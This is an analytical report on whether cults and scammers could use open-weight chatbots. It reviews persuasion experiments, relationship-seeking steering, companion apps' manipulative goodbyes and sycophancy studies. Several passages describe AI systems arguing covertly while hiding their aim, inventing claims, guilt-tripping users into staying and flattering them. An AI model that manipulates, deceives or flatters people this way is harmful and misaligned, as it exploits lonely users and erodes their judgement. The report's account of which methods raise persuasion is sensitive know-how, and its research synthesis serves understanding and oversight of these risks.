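Developers can also protect an open-weight model against misuse by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. If that data doesn't cover how to make a particular weapon, the model can provide little help with making one, even if someone removes its refusals. They would have to find the missing information elsewhere and train the model on it.

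Persuasion does not depend on a comparable body of secret knowledge. A model learns a warm tone from novels, letters, advice columns and forums where strangers comfort one another, and learns how to argue from essays, sermons and court judgments. A developer who filtered all of that out would no longer have a useful chatbot. The developer could filter out only the recruiting manuals of known cults, but the model could still learn to compliment people from almost any other text, and Galanti's hosts in California won her over by praising her dance and keeping her company. The group can supply its own doctrine through a system prompt or document retrieval.

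Filtering the training data could even backfire, because texts that explain how groups control people also help those trying to get out, and a filter removes them for every user. A mother who asks a chatbot why her son has stopped calling since he joined a meditation group would be better off with a model trained on the work of Lifton and Hassan. Filtering remains worthwhile against an extremist movement that wants technical help with weapons, but the model could still write the movement's propaganda.

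### What customisation cannot supply

To train a model to recruit, a group would need to know what works. Even with a transcript of every conversation at its London workshops, the Unification Church would have had fewer than 40 lasting successes to learn from, and no easy way of telling which remarks had mattered. To distinguish a method that keeps 5% of guests from one that keeps 4%, it would have needed about 6,700 guests for each method. (This assumes the usual standards of a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.)

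A group could train a model on something quicker to measure, such as whether people reply. But the model would then learn to keep people chatting, which may have little to do with getting them to join. A romance scammer has an advantage because he can count payments, which arrive within weeks.

Another limit is long-term memory. A model's parameters do not change during a conversation, so it retains nothing unless other software gives it the earlier messages again. A conversation of 200 messages a day, at 25 words each, reaches 300,000 words in two months, about three times what fits into Llama 3.1 8B's input. The software then has to summarise or search the old messages, and it may miss something a real friend would remember, such as a mother's funeral.

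Models can also drift from their operator's goal. In FAR.AI's test, models attempted persuasion less often over ten rounds, as conversations moved off topic or the model began to flatter the listener. Ten rounds is short compared with the weeks it takes to befriend someone. However, the models tested dated from 2025 or earlier, and better models and memory software are likely to reduce both problems.

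Doctrinal errors matter more to a sect than to a swindler, who can make up his story as he goes. Some of the smallest models in the ADL's test gave partly nonsensical answers, and nearly all the addresses Gemma-3 gave were wrong. Document retrieval helps only if the program finds the right passage, and a leader's sermons over thirty years probably contradict one another. If a chatbot told a member she could visit her expelled brother, it would weaken the rule that keeps her in the group. Some leaders may want to be the only source of answers to such questions.

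Somebody also has to buy or rent the hardware, fix it when it fails, and fine-tune again whenever the group moves to a better model, because an adapter normally works only with the model it was made for. One competent volunteer could do this for a small group, but many small groups do not have one. A volunteer who later leaves can tell outsiders how the group talks to recruits. Running costs rise with the number of messages, so they matter most to a scam that courts many people at once.

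The quality of open models is becoming less of an obstacle. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago the best closed models reached the scores open ones have now. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. In cyber capabilities, the lag is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

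*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But none of these figures measures warmth or persuasiveness, and a group that wants friendly conversation has little use for the latest advances in programming and mathematics.

Size is a bigger practical problem than the lag. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 550 GB even at 4 bits each, so it would need at least seven H100s. A small group must either use a weaker model that fits on its own machine or rent access to a large one from a hosting firm. If it rents, it again depends on a company that can close its account.

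### Who can still intervene

A developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them. Its licence can forbid abuse, but as the ADL points out, developers and platforms often rely on licences they have no means of enforcing. The developer has much more influence before release, when it chooses the training data, tests the model and decides whether to publish the weights.

Model repositories, the websites where people share models and adapters, can take down a model made for abuse and ban whoever uploaded it. This makes such models harder for unskilled people to find, but it does not affect copies that others have already downloaded. People can also share adapters without a repository, since a 125 MB adapter fits on a memory stick. A sect that fine-tunes a model for its own use has no need to upload it.

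Hosting firms are in a stronger position because their customers need them every day. Some are very large; Fireworks alone processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. Such a firm could look for suspicious patterns, such as one customer holding hundreds of affectionate conversations with strangers. But legitimate companion apps produce the same pattern, and many businesses choose a host that promises not to read or keep their data.

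A group that runs a model on its own hardware doesn't need a hosting firm. It still has to reach people, usually through a social network, dating app or messaging service. Those companies can suspend an account for deceiving people without knowing which model, if any, wrote the messages.

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Such a system is illegal if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban has applied since February 2025 and covers both the sale and use of these systems, including those released as open source.

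A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or difficult social or economic circumstances. That list does not include loneliness or bereavement by name, though recruiters look for both. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) treat lawful persuasion as outside both bans.

A chatbot would therefore probably be legal if it introduced itself as the voice of a church and argued for the church's teaching, but probably illegal if it posed as a human friend, concealed the church's name and persuaded a widow to sign over her house. Many cases would fall between these. For example, if the widow also had forty new friends in the church, it would be hard to prove that the chatbot had impaired her judgement.

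The lawyers Evans and Nance put the maximum penalty at 7% of global annual turnover. That is a serious threat to a company, and perhaps to a registered church with property in Europe, but it is unlikely to deter a scam operation outside Europe that already ignores fraud laws.

Enforcement has so far concentrated on the companies that develop models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The first test of the rules concerned incidents at AI laboratories (Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). Action against a group that misuses a downloaded model would probably fall largely to national authorities, which many countries have been slow to set up. By March 2026 only eight member states had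 given the Commission their contact point (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

Gao also describes a simpler rule, in force since August 2026, that chatbots must tell people they are talking to an AI. This rule may be easier to enforce against a covert recruiter than the ban on manipulation, because an investigator would not have to prove impaired judgement or harm.

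## Training a model to persuade: the 76,977-person experiments

A group that trained its own chatbot would presumably want it to be more persuasive than one it could download. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of whether training achieves this. Researchers from several universities and the UK government's AI Security Institute had 19 language models argue with British adults about politics. A small open-weight model became much more persuasive, but hardly any of the gain came from fine-tuning it. The results are nonetheless often read as proof that anyone with a laptop can turn such a model into a master persuader.

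### How the experiments worked

The three studies ran from December 2024 to May 2025 on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Some people took part more than once, so the total of 76,977 participants represents 42,357 individuals. Each participant received one of 707 political stances, for example that Britain should reach net zero emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated their support for the stance, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. Their attitude score was the average of the three ratings, with the second reversed.

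Participants then explained their view in writing, chatted with a model and rated the stance again. The researchers told the model to argue for the stance whatever the participant thought, and not to admit that it was trying to persuade. People could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

A control group chatted with a model about something neutral, such as cats or working from home. The persuasive effect is the average final attitude of people who had the political conversation minus that of the control group, adjusted for initial attitudes and measured in percentage points (pp) on the 0 to 100 scale. The control group is needed because people's answers can change simply from being asked the same question twice.

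An effect of 9 pp is an average change in people's ratings, not the percentage of people who changed sides. Someone who moves from 40 to 49 still opposes the policy. The same average could also come from a few large conversions among many people who did not move at all.

### Bigger models and better instructions

Larger models were more persuasive. Across all the models, those trained with ten times as much computing power moved people by an extra 1.59 pp on average. In the first study, the smallest model, a Qwen with half a billion parameters, moved people by about 1 pp, Llama 3.1 8B by 5 pp and Llama 3.1 405B by nearly 9 pp.

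Among the leading closed models, size mattered less than how the developer had trained them. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted opinions by 11.8 percentage points and the August 2024 version by 8.6, although the two are thought to be the same size. GPT-4.5, which is probably much larger, shifted them by 10.5 points.

The researchers also varied the system prompt. In the simplest version, they told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, and in seven others they asked for a particular approach.

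| Approach in the system prompt | Change from the simplest prompt (pp) |
|---|---|
| Facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Free choice among all the approaches | +1.37 |
| Debating rhetoric | +1.26 |
| Showing that other people agree | +0.04 |
| Storytelling | −0.02 |
| Appealing to the person's moral values | −0.78 |
| Listening first, then arguing | −1.53 |

The approaches that ranked near the bottom are closer to what recruiters do. Galanti's hosts won her over with company and attention rather than lectures. In these experiments, attentive listening persuaded people less than using no particular method. But a participant who spends half of a nine-minute conversation describing her own views hears fewer arguments, whereas the Church had a whole weekend with Galanti and wanted her attachment more than her agreement. Hackenburg and colleagues add that such methods may work less well when an AI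 uses them.

### Two ways to train for persuasion

In the second study, the researchers tried supervised fine-tuning and a reward model on two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 405B.

To find examples of successful persuasion for fine-tuning, the researchers predicted each earlier participant's final attitude from the person's initial attitude, background and assigned issue. They kept conversations after which people had moved much further than predicted, and fine-tuned the Llama models on 9,270 of them. One weakness of this method is that a participant who was already wavering may change her mind after a mediocre argument, which the model then learns to imitate.

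The reward model was a version of GPT-4o. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how persuasive the whole exchange would turn out to be. At each turn, the persuading model drafted *k* different replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score. If *h* is the conversation so far and *y*₁, …, *y*ₖ are the drafts, the rule is

chosen reply = the *y*ᵢ with the largest *r*(*h*, *y*ᵢ), for *i* = 1, …, *k*

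where *r* is the reward model's score. This is called best-of-*k* selection. The second study used 12 drafts and the third used 20.

Selection helps more when the drafts differ more. If their scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, the best of 12 will on average score about 1.63*σ* above the mean, and the best of 20 about 1.87*σ*, so the gain from each extra draft shrinks quickly. A model that writes nearly the same reply every time has a small *σ* and gains little. The effect on real people also depends on how well the scores predict persuasion.

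| Version | Llama 3.1 8B (pp) | Llama 3.1 405B (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| No persuasion training | 5.93 | 7.64 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.72 | 7.81 |
| Best-of-12 selection | 8.97 | 9.76 |
| Both | 9.07 | 9.93 |

Averaged over both models, selection added 2.32 percentage points and fine-tuning added 0.26. The 95% confidence interval for fine-tuning runs from −0.17 to 0.69 points, so its true effect may be zero and is unlikely to be much above half a point.

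### Changed parameters or chosen replies?

The small model gained a total of 3.14 pp from fine-tuning and selecting among replies. Fine-tuning accounts for 0.79 pp of this, or a quarter, if we count it first, but only 0.10 pp, or 3%, if we count it after selection. For the large model, its share is about 7% in either order. At least three quarters of the gain, and probably more, therefore came from selecting among replies, which doesn't change the Llama model's parameters.

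With selection, the small model was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored 8.55 pp in the same study. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could use such methods to get around developers' safeguards, for example to promote radical political or religious ideologies. That worry is reasonable, but the system they tested relied on a closed reward model that they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI could have cut off access to it. An operator could instead train an open-weight reward model, which would probably work to some degree, but the researchers did not test one.

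Data would be a bigger obstacle than hardware. The researchers trained the reward model on 56,283 conversations, each with a measured change of opinion. At £12 an hour, the rate they paid in a later study, paying participants for nine minutes per conversation would cost about £100,000, excluding time spent on questionnaires. The researchers keep the transcripts private, partly because, as they explain in the later study, people could use transcripts labelled with persuasion outcomes to train persuasive models.

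The small model's gain also looks large because its starting point was low. The version without persuasion training was Meta's raw model, which the researchers had taught to converse using 100,000 ordinary dialogues, rather than the chatbot that Meta distributes. They trained the other raw models the same way so that they could compare sizes fairly. In the first study, they tested two versions of one open-weight model, Qwen1.5-72B. The version with their own conversational training moved people by 6.3 pp, and the chat version released by its developer, Alibaba, moved them by 8.7 pp. Downloading the developer's chat version therefore increased persuasion by about as much as using the reward model.

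Selection helped much less with models that had already been through a developer's full training. The closed models gained only 0.63 pp on average, possibly because their drafts were more alike. Developers also train the leading open-weight models of 2026 extensively. If these models respond to selection as the closed models did, a group that added a reward model to one of them could expect a gain of under 1 pp rather than 3.

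Training can evidently make a model more persuasive, since Alibaba and OpenAI both achieved this, but they used general training on a scale no sect could match. Fine-tuning on nine thousand persuasive dialogues, by contrast, had almost no effect on persuasiveness.

A smaller experiment suggests the opposite. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports on 835 people who read texts about ten divisive political issues. Supervised fine-tuning on argumentative material made the texts more persuasive. A further stage of preference optimisation, which adjusts the parameters towards preferred answers, produced no significant further gain. With five groups of about 170 people, the study could easily have missed a modest gain from that last stage, but the positive result for fine-tuning is harder to dismiss. Participants read finished texts rather than conversing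 with the model, so fine-tuning may be more useful for writing a tract than for holding a discussion. The model had also been trained on conspiracy material first, so the results are a poor guide to what would happen with an ordinary chatbot.

### What the 51% and 27% mean

Hackenburg and colleagues report that training methods raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% and prompting by as much as 27%. These are relative increases. The 51% compares the small Llama with and without selection (8.97 / 5.93 = 1.51), a difference of 3 percentage points. The 27% compares the facts-and-evidence prompt with the simplest one (10.60 / 8.34 = 1.27), a difference of just over 2 percentage points. The average gains are more useful for choosing between methods.

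| Method | Average gain (pp) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-*k* selection, Llama models | 2.32 | 32% |
| Facts-and-evidence prompt | 2.29 | 27% |
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.59 | 15% |
| Best-of-*k* selection, closed models | 0.63 | 6% |
| Personalisation | 0.43 | 5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, Llama models | 0.26 | 4% |

Asking the model for facts and evidence, which takes a paragraph in a system prompt, therefore increased persuasion as much as a reward model trained on tens of thousands of conversations. A group could combine these methods. To estimate the effect, the researchers used machine learning to pick out the 500 conversations whose model, prompt, training and personalisation looked most persuasive. These conversations shifted people's views by 15.9 pp, compared with 9.4 pp for the average conversation. Among people who had initially disagreed with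 the stance, the effect was 26.1 pp.

### Personalisation

Personalising the model's persuasion, much as recruiters adapt to the person in front of them, added only 0.43 pp on average, and no version added more than 1 pp. The researchers tried giving the model the participant's initial score and written reasons. They also tried fine-tuning and reward models that used age, gender, education, party and several other details.

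Other studies disagree about the value of personalisation. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) contrasts an experiment in which GPT-4, given demographic facts about its opponent, beat human debaters with larger studies that found personalisation had little benefit over a strong general prompt. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals for donations raised more than general ones in one study but not in the other, and appeals personalised for the wrong sort of person consistently did worse than general ones. Research is also scarce. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that had explicitly tried personalisation.

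The small effect of personalisation in political arguments is weak evidence about its value for finding and befriending targets, because a recruiter would want different information from what these researchers supplied. Knowing that a woman is 54 and votes Labour may help a little in an argument about rail fares, but a recruiter deciding whom to approach and when would want to know that her husband died in March and that she has hardly spoken to anyone since.

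### Many claims, some of them false

The most persuasive conversations contained the most factual claims. The researchers used GPT-4o to count the fact-checkable claims, 466,769 in all, and compared its counts on a sample of messages with those of two professional fact-checkers. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 percentage points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions.

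The number of claims cannot explain all of the 2.32 pp gain from best-of-*k* selection. Selection led the Llama models to make 1.15 more claims per conversation, which at 0.30 pp each would account for about 0.35 pp. The reward model may have picked more relevant claims or rewarded some other feature that nobody measured.

A version of GPT-4o with web access rated 81% of the models' claims as more accurate than not, but the settings that persuaded best tended to be less accurate. When the researchers asked the March 2025 version of GPT-4o for facts and evidence, its claims per conversation rose from fewer than 10 to more than 25, and the share rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In the 500 most persuasive conversations, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Best-of-*k* selection made the Llama models slightly less accurate, while supervised fine-tuning made them about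 5 percentage points more accurate but no more persuasive.

The models' false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information, it made slightly more false claims and was, if anything, slightly less persuasive. More likely, a model asked for a great many facts runs out of accurate ones and starts making mistakes.

These errors would matter more to a high-control group than they did in the experiments. Participants had nine minutes and little reason to look anything up. Someone who spends months considering a new faith can check what the chatbot told her, or ask a friend to, and one obvious falsehood might make her doubt the rest. A persuasive but inaccurate model is therefore most useful to a group that controls what its members read or has already taught them not to trust outside sources.

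### How much of the effect lasted

A month after the first study, the researchers asked participants about the same issues again. GPT-4o's effect had fallen from 8.8 to 3.2 percentage points in one set of nine-minute conversations and from 9.0 to 3.8 points in another, so 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

Some participants read a 200-word message from GPT-4o instead of talking to it. The message shifted their opinions by 6.1 pp that day, clearly less than a conversation did. A month later, its effect was 3.0 pp, almost the same as the 3.2 pp left from the conversations. Although the 3.0 pp estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 4.5 pp, an organisation that cared only about opinions a month later might have done nearly as well with a short written message.

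### Against debaters and fundraisers

These results do not show whether a chatbot would do better than a group's own recruiters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. The debaters could choose their issues and prepare in advance, and the best persuaders could win £1,000. Participants did not learn whether they were writing to a person or a machine.

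AI moved opinions by about 14 percentage points in the first two experiments. Debaters moved them 6.0 points less. The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at key moments, which narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. No individual human outperformed the AI.

The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from speed and volume. It wrote nearly 300 words per message and replied in under a second, while a debater wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' speed and message length, its claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. Whether they felt their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

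In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to the AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. Participants also found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to, which suggests it might be good at befriending people as well as arguing.

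Every AI in these experiments was a closed model that the researchers customised only with a system prompt, without fine-tuning or a reward model. A group that wanted a chatbot more persuasive than a champion debater would therefore not need an open-weight model, unless the developer's guardrails or monitoring interfered.

The advantage shrank with time. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated their attitudes again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4 pp, too small to distinguish from zero. When people in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, the researchers detected no remaining effect of either the AI or the canvassers.

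The human persuaders were all strangers to the people they wrote to, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. This matters for high-control groups because many recruits join through someone they know. The relevant comparison would then be between the AI and a sister or colleague, rather than a champion debater.

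### From opinions to coercive persuasion

All these experiments measured ordinary persuasion, since participants could stop, check claims and talk to other people. The consent form in the 2025 experiments warned them that they might talk to an AI. The results may understate or overstate what a coercive group could do with the same software, depending on the task.

The experiments probably overstate how persuasive a chatbot would be in recruitment, because participants were paid to have the conversation, whereas a stranger approached online can ignore the message. Hackenburg and colleagues think this may be the main limit on AI persuasion in practice, since the long, fact-filled conversations that work best are also hard to get people to sit through. This is less of a problem for a group that already controls its members' time, because it can require them to spend an hour a day with the chatbot.

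The topics were also unusually well suited to a model that persuades by supplying many facts. A model can produce thirty facts about carbon emissions, but it would struggle to find thirty checkable facts to support a leader's claim to be divine. It could do better with claims about the outside world, such as the claim that doctors conceal the side effects of medicines. Participants could also change their minds about net zero without losing their friends, their jobs or their sense of who they are, all of which a convert may have to give up.

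Agreeing with something is also different from acting on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments in which chatbots tried to get people to sign real petitions. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, this work showed that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be unrelated, and that information-dense conversations are less effective at producing action. The Save the Children experiment did change behaviour, but participants were giving away at most £1 they had just been given, which is very different from handing over their savings. Still, the AI did three times as well as professionals at asking for money, which might encourage scammers.

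Isolation could make the effects last longer than they did in these experiments. Participants went back to their usual newspapers, friends and arguments, which is probably one reason their opinions drifted back, much as the apparent Communism of Lifton's prisoners faded after their release. A group that decides what its members read and whom they meet could prevent some of that drift with or without a chatbot, though a chatbot could at least repeat the message every day. The experiments did not test whether repetition would add to the effect or merely bore people, because each conversation stood alone. Testing that requires longer trials, such as one in which a chatbot covertly argued with its users for eight weeks.

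## Weeks of contact with a chatbot: belief, dependence and isolation

High-control groups influence people over months, so a nine-minute conversation is a poor guide to what a chatbot could do for such a group. Researchers have since run trials lasting three to eight weeks. The results suggest that prolonged contact increases people's attachment to a chatbot more than it changes their opinions, and that it has little effect on how much time they spend with other people.

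### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without revealing that it was doing so. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

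Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a question with two possible answers, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The 21 points are the share of people giving a different answer, so they cannot be compared with the rating-scale shifts in the 76,977-person experiments.

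The gap is most likely due to limited exposure, because the covert chatbot had to wait for its user to mention the policy. Someone who mentioned it three times in eight weeks would have heard three short arguments. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation, so experiments that assign people to one probably overstate the danger to democracies. AI is also less persuasive when it has to be brief. Hackenburg and colleagues found that restricting AI's speed and message length eliminated its lead over coached debaters.

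Timing may also have favoured the open conversation, which came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade. In the earlier experiments, about 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If the same happened here, the open conversation's effect would fall to 0.14 standard deviations, still four times the covert effect, so fading would explain only part of the gap.

Secrecy probably made the covert chatbot more persuasive. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants first saw a card that disclosed the chatbot's persuasive aim and its exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion on all 60 political issues in the study, by an estimated 2 points or more on each.

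The result counts against one strategy a high-control group might use, which is to give outsiders a useful general assistant that slips in the group's ideas. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues more broadly that the persuasive power measured in studies has not appeared in the real world. The result is less relevant to a chatbot that members must consult about doctrine every day, because doctrine comes up in every conversation. The covert chatbot also argued against its users' existing views, while a recruiter can look for people who already half agree.

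### A friendlier or colder Llama

Groups tend to win people over with company before they win them over with doctrine, so attachment may matter more to them than opinions do. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested it with an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They customised the model in a way that falls between a system prompt and fine-tuning. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained a list of the same length, called a steering vector, that pushes the model towards seeking a relationship with its user. They then changed the activations according to

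*h*′ = *h* + *λv*

where *h* is the original activations, *v* is the steering vector and *λ* sets the dose. At *λ* = 1 the model joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in getting closer to the user. At *λ* = −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it was ordinary Llama. The model's own parameters stayed the same throughout.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned whether people discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the model could draw on earlier conversations. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

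| Outcome | Difference (pp) |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Relying on it between sessions | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal information | +2.5 |

Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, the friendlier behaviour caused these differences. The differences are modest, but they came from less than four hours of conversation over a month.

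People's attachment grew even as their enjoyment fell. In the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. They also felt less understood as the weeks went by. But their sadness at ending conversations grew, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access.

Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because they liked the model less over time but were sadder to leave it. That figure is less alarming than it sounds, since about a quarter of people would fall into this category by chance if both trends were pure noise. The comparison between versions is more informative. The pattern was about 4 percentage points more common among people who used a relationship-seeking version than among those who used a relationship-avoiding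 one, or one more person in every 23. The difference rose to about 9 points, or one in every 11, when people also discussed personal matters instead of politics.

The researchers also tested attachment by letting people spend extra time saying goodbye to the model at the end, and 44% did. The odds were twice as high as in a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to the model only once, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups. The relationship-seeking versions did not get significantly more goodbyes overall than the relationship-avoiding ones.

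One belief did change over the month. Participants who used the relationship-seeking versions became 4.9 points more inclined to think that AI really is conscious, while a single conversation had no detectable effect on this belief a month later. The model talked throughout as if it had a life of its own, so it did not have to argue that it was conscious. A group might therefore change what people believe about the chatbot itself more easily than what they believe about economics.

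Kirk and colleagues needed an open-weight model because steering requires access to the activations. A high-control group would have much less need of one. Attachment peaked at a moderate steering strength of *λ* = 0.5, and stronger relationship-seeking put people off. When the researchers scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, the median 2025 model behaved like Llama at about *λ* = 0.28, which is more than half the strength at which attachment peaked. A system prompt could probably make up much of the difference, though users may be able to get a model to stop following its prompt.

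The model's memory also had little effect on most outcomes, although participants clearly noticed when it remembered them. A chatbot's forgetfulness may therefore be a smaller obstacle to befriending someone than it seems, at least in the first month.

### Heavy users

Average effects can hide a few people who become very attached. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines differences between users in a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, a closed model, and the researchers gave the voice versions custom system prompts. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

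These assignments made little difference. Compared with text, the two voices were associated with slightly less loneliness (regression coefficients of −0.04 and −0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4) and less emotional dependence (−0.07 and −0.11 on a scale from 1 to 5). People who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but slightly less dependent on the chatbot.

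Even these comparisons are not purely random, because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for how long each person chatted, which depended partly on the assigned version. People with the engaging voice spent 6.2 minutes a day with ChatGPT, and those using text spent 4.4. Adjusting for something the treatment has changed can distort the estimate of the treatment's effect.

People who chatted for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the month, socialised less and were more dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels. But participants chose how long to chat, so these results are correlations. For example, a man whose girlfriend leaves him in the second week may see fewer people and talk to ChatGPT more, and the data would look the same as if ChatGPT had kept him from his friends.

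Across the whole trial, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly. The researchers had no comparison group without a chatbot, and they concede that holidays or the season could explain the change. They also learned little about people who talk to a chatbot for hours, because participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged 28.

Users who become very attached to a chatbot may be rare but important to a group, which doesn't need the average user to become attached. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional cues. The London workshops kept only 4% of their guests for two years, and a chatbot that formed a strong bond with a similar share of its users could be just as useful to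 a group. None of these trials can show whether the few very attached users would follow a chatbot into a group.

### Making it harder to say goodbye

Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, have a commercial reason to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps responded when a user tried to leave. The researchers used GPT-4o to simulate a user, sent a goodbye after four exchanges, and recorded the app's reply. They did this 200 times for each app.

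De Freitas and colleagues judged 59% of the replies on PolyBuzz to be emotionally manipulative, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, an app designed for mental wellness, gave no such replies. Their overall figure of 37.4% excludes Flourish, and including it would lower the figure to 31%. The most common tactic was to complain that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the chatbot would suffer, or described it physically holding the user back.

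The researchers tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 Americans chat for 15 minutes with a companion based on GPT-4 and then say goodbye. Each person got one of six scripted replies at random and could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed (seconds) | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | 16 | 0.2 |
| Plea that the chatbot needs the user | 42 | 0.9 |
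| Complaint about leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the polite one, by 0.38 to 1.02 standard deviations. The most effective reply added 82 seconds. De Freitas and colleagues describe the increase in engagement as up to fourteenfold, but the baseline was only a quarter of a message, so the absolute increase was small.

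In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after the manipulative reply, 75% of users repeated that they were leaving, and many stayed only to be polite. People answered the hint because they were curious, while the pushier replies made them angry. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why they stayed. In a further experiment, such tactics made people feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app, especially when the replies were needy or coercive.

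Guilt might work better on someone who has talked to a chatbot for months, since people usually feel it towards those they are close to. But delaying the end of a conversation is very different from stopping someone from leaving a group. The technique needs no fine-tuning, because one scripted sentence was enough. However, a group that used its needier versions might drive away people who had been willing to stay.

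### Flattery and other people

A chatbot can also hold people by agreeing with them, which researchers call sycophancy. This resembles the praise that greeted Galanti's dance in California, except that a chatbot can give it about anything, at any hour. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested how sycophancy affects people's other relationships. The researchers used a system prompt to make GPT-4o affirm whatever its users thought, and compared it with a neutral version that presented several perspectives without taking sides.

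Even a single conversation had some effect. The researchers had 592 people discuss a personal problem with one of the two versions, then imagine discussing it with a friend, relative or romantic partner. Those who had talked to the flattering version expected to need more effort to be understood (0.18 standard deviations) and were more inclined to feel that they had talked about the problem enough (0.26). Both effects were larger when people imagined a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner.

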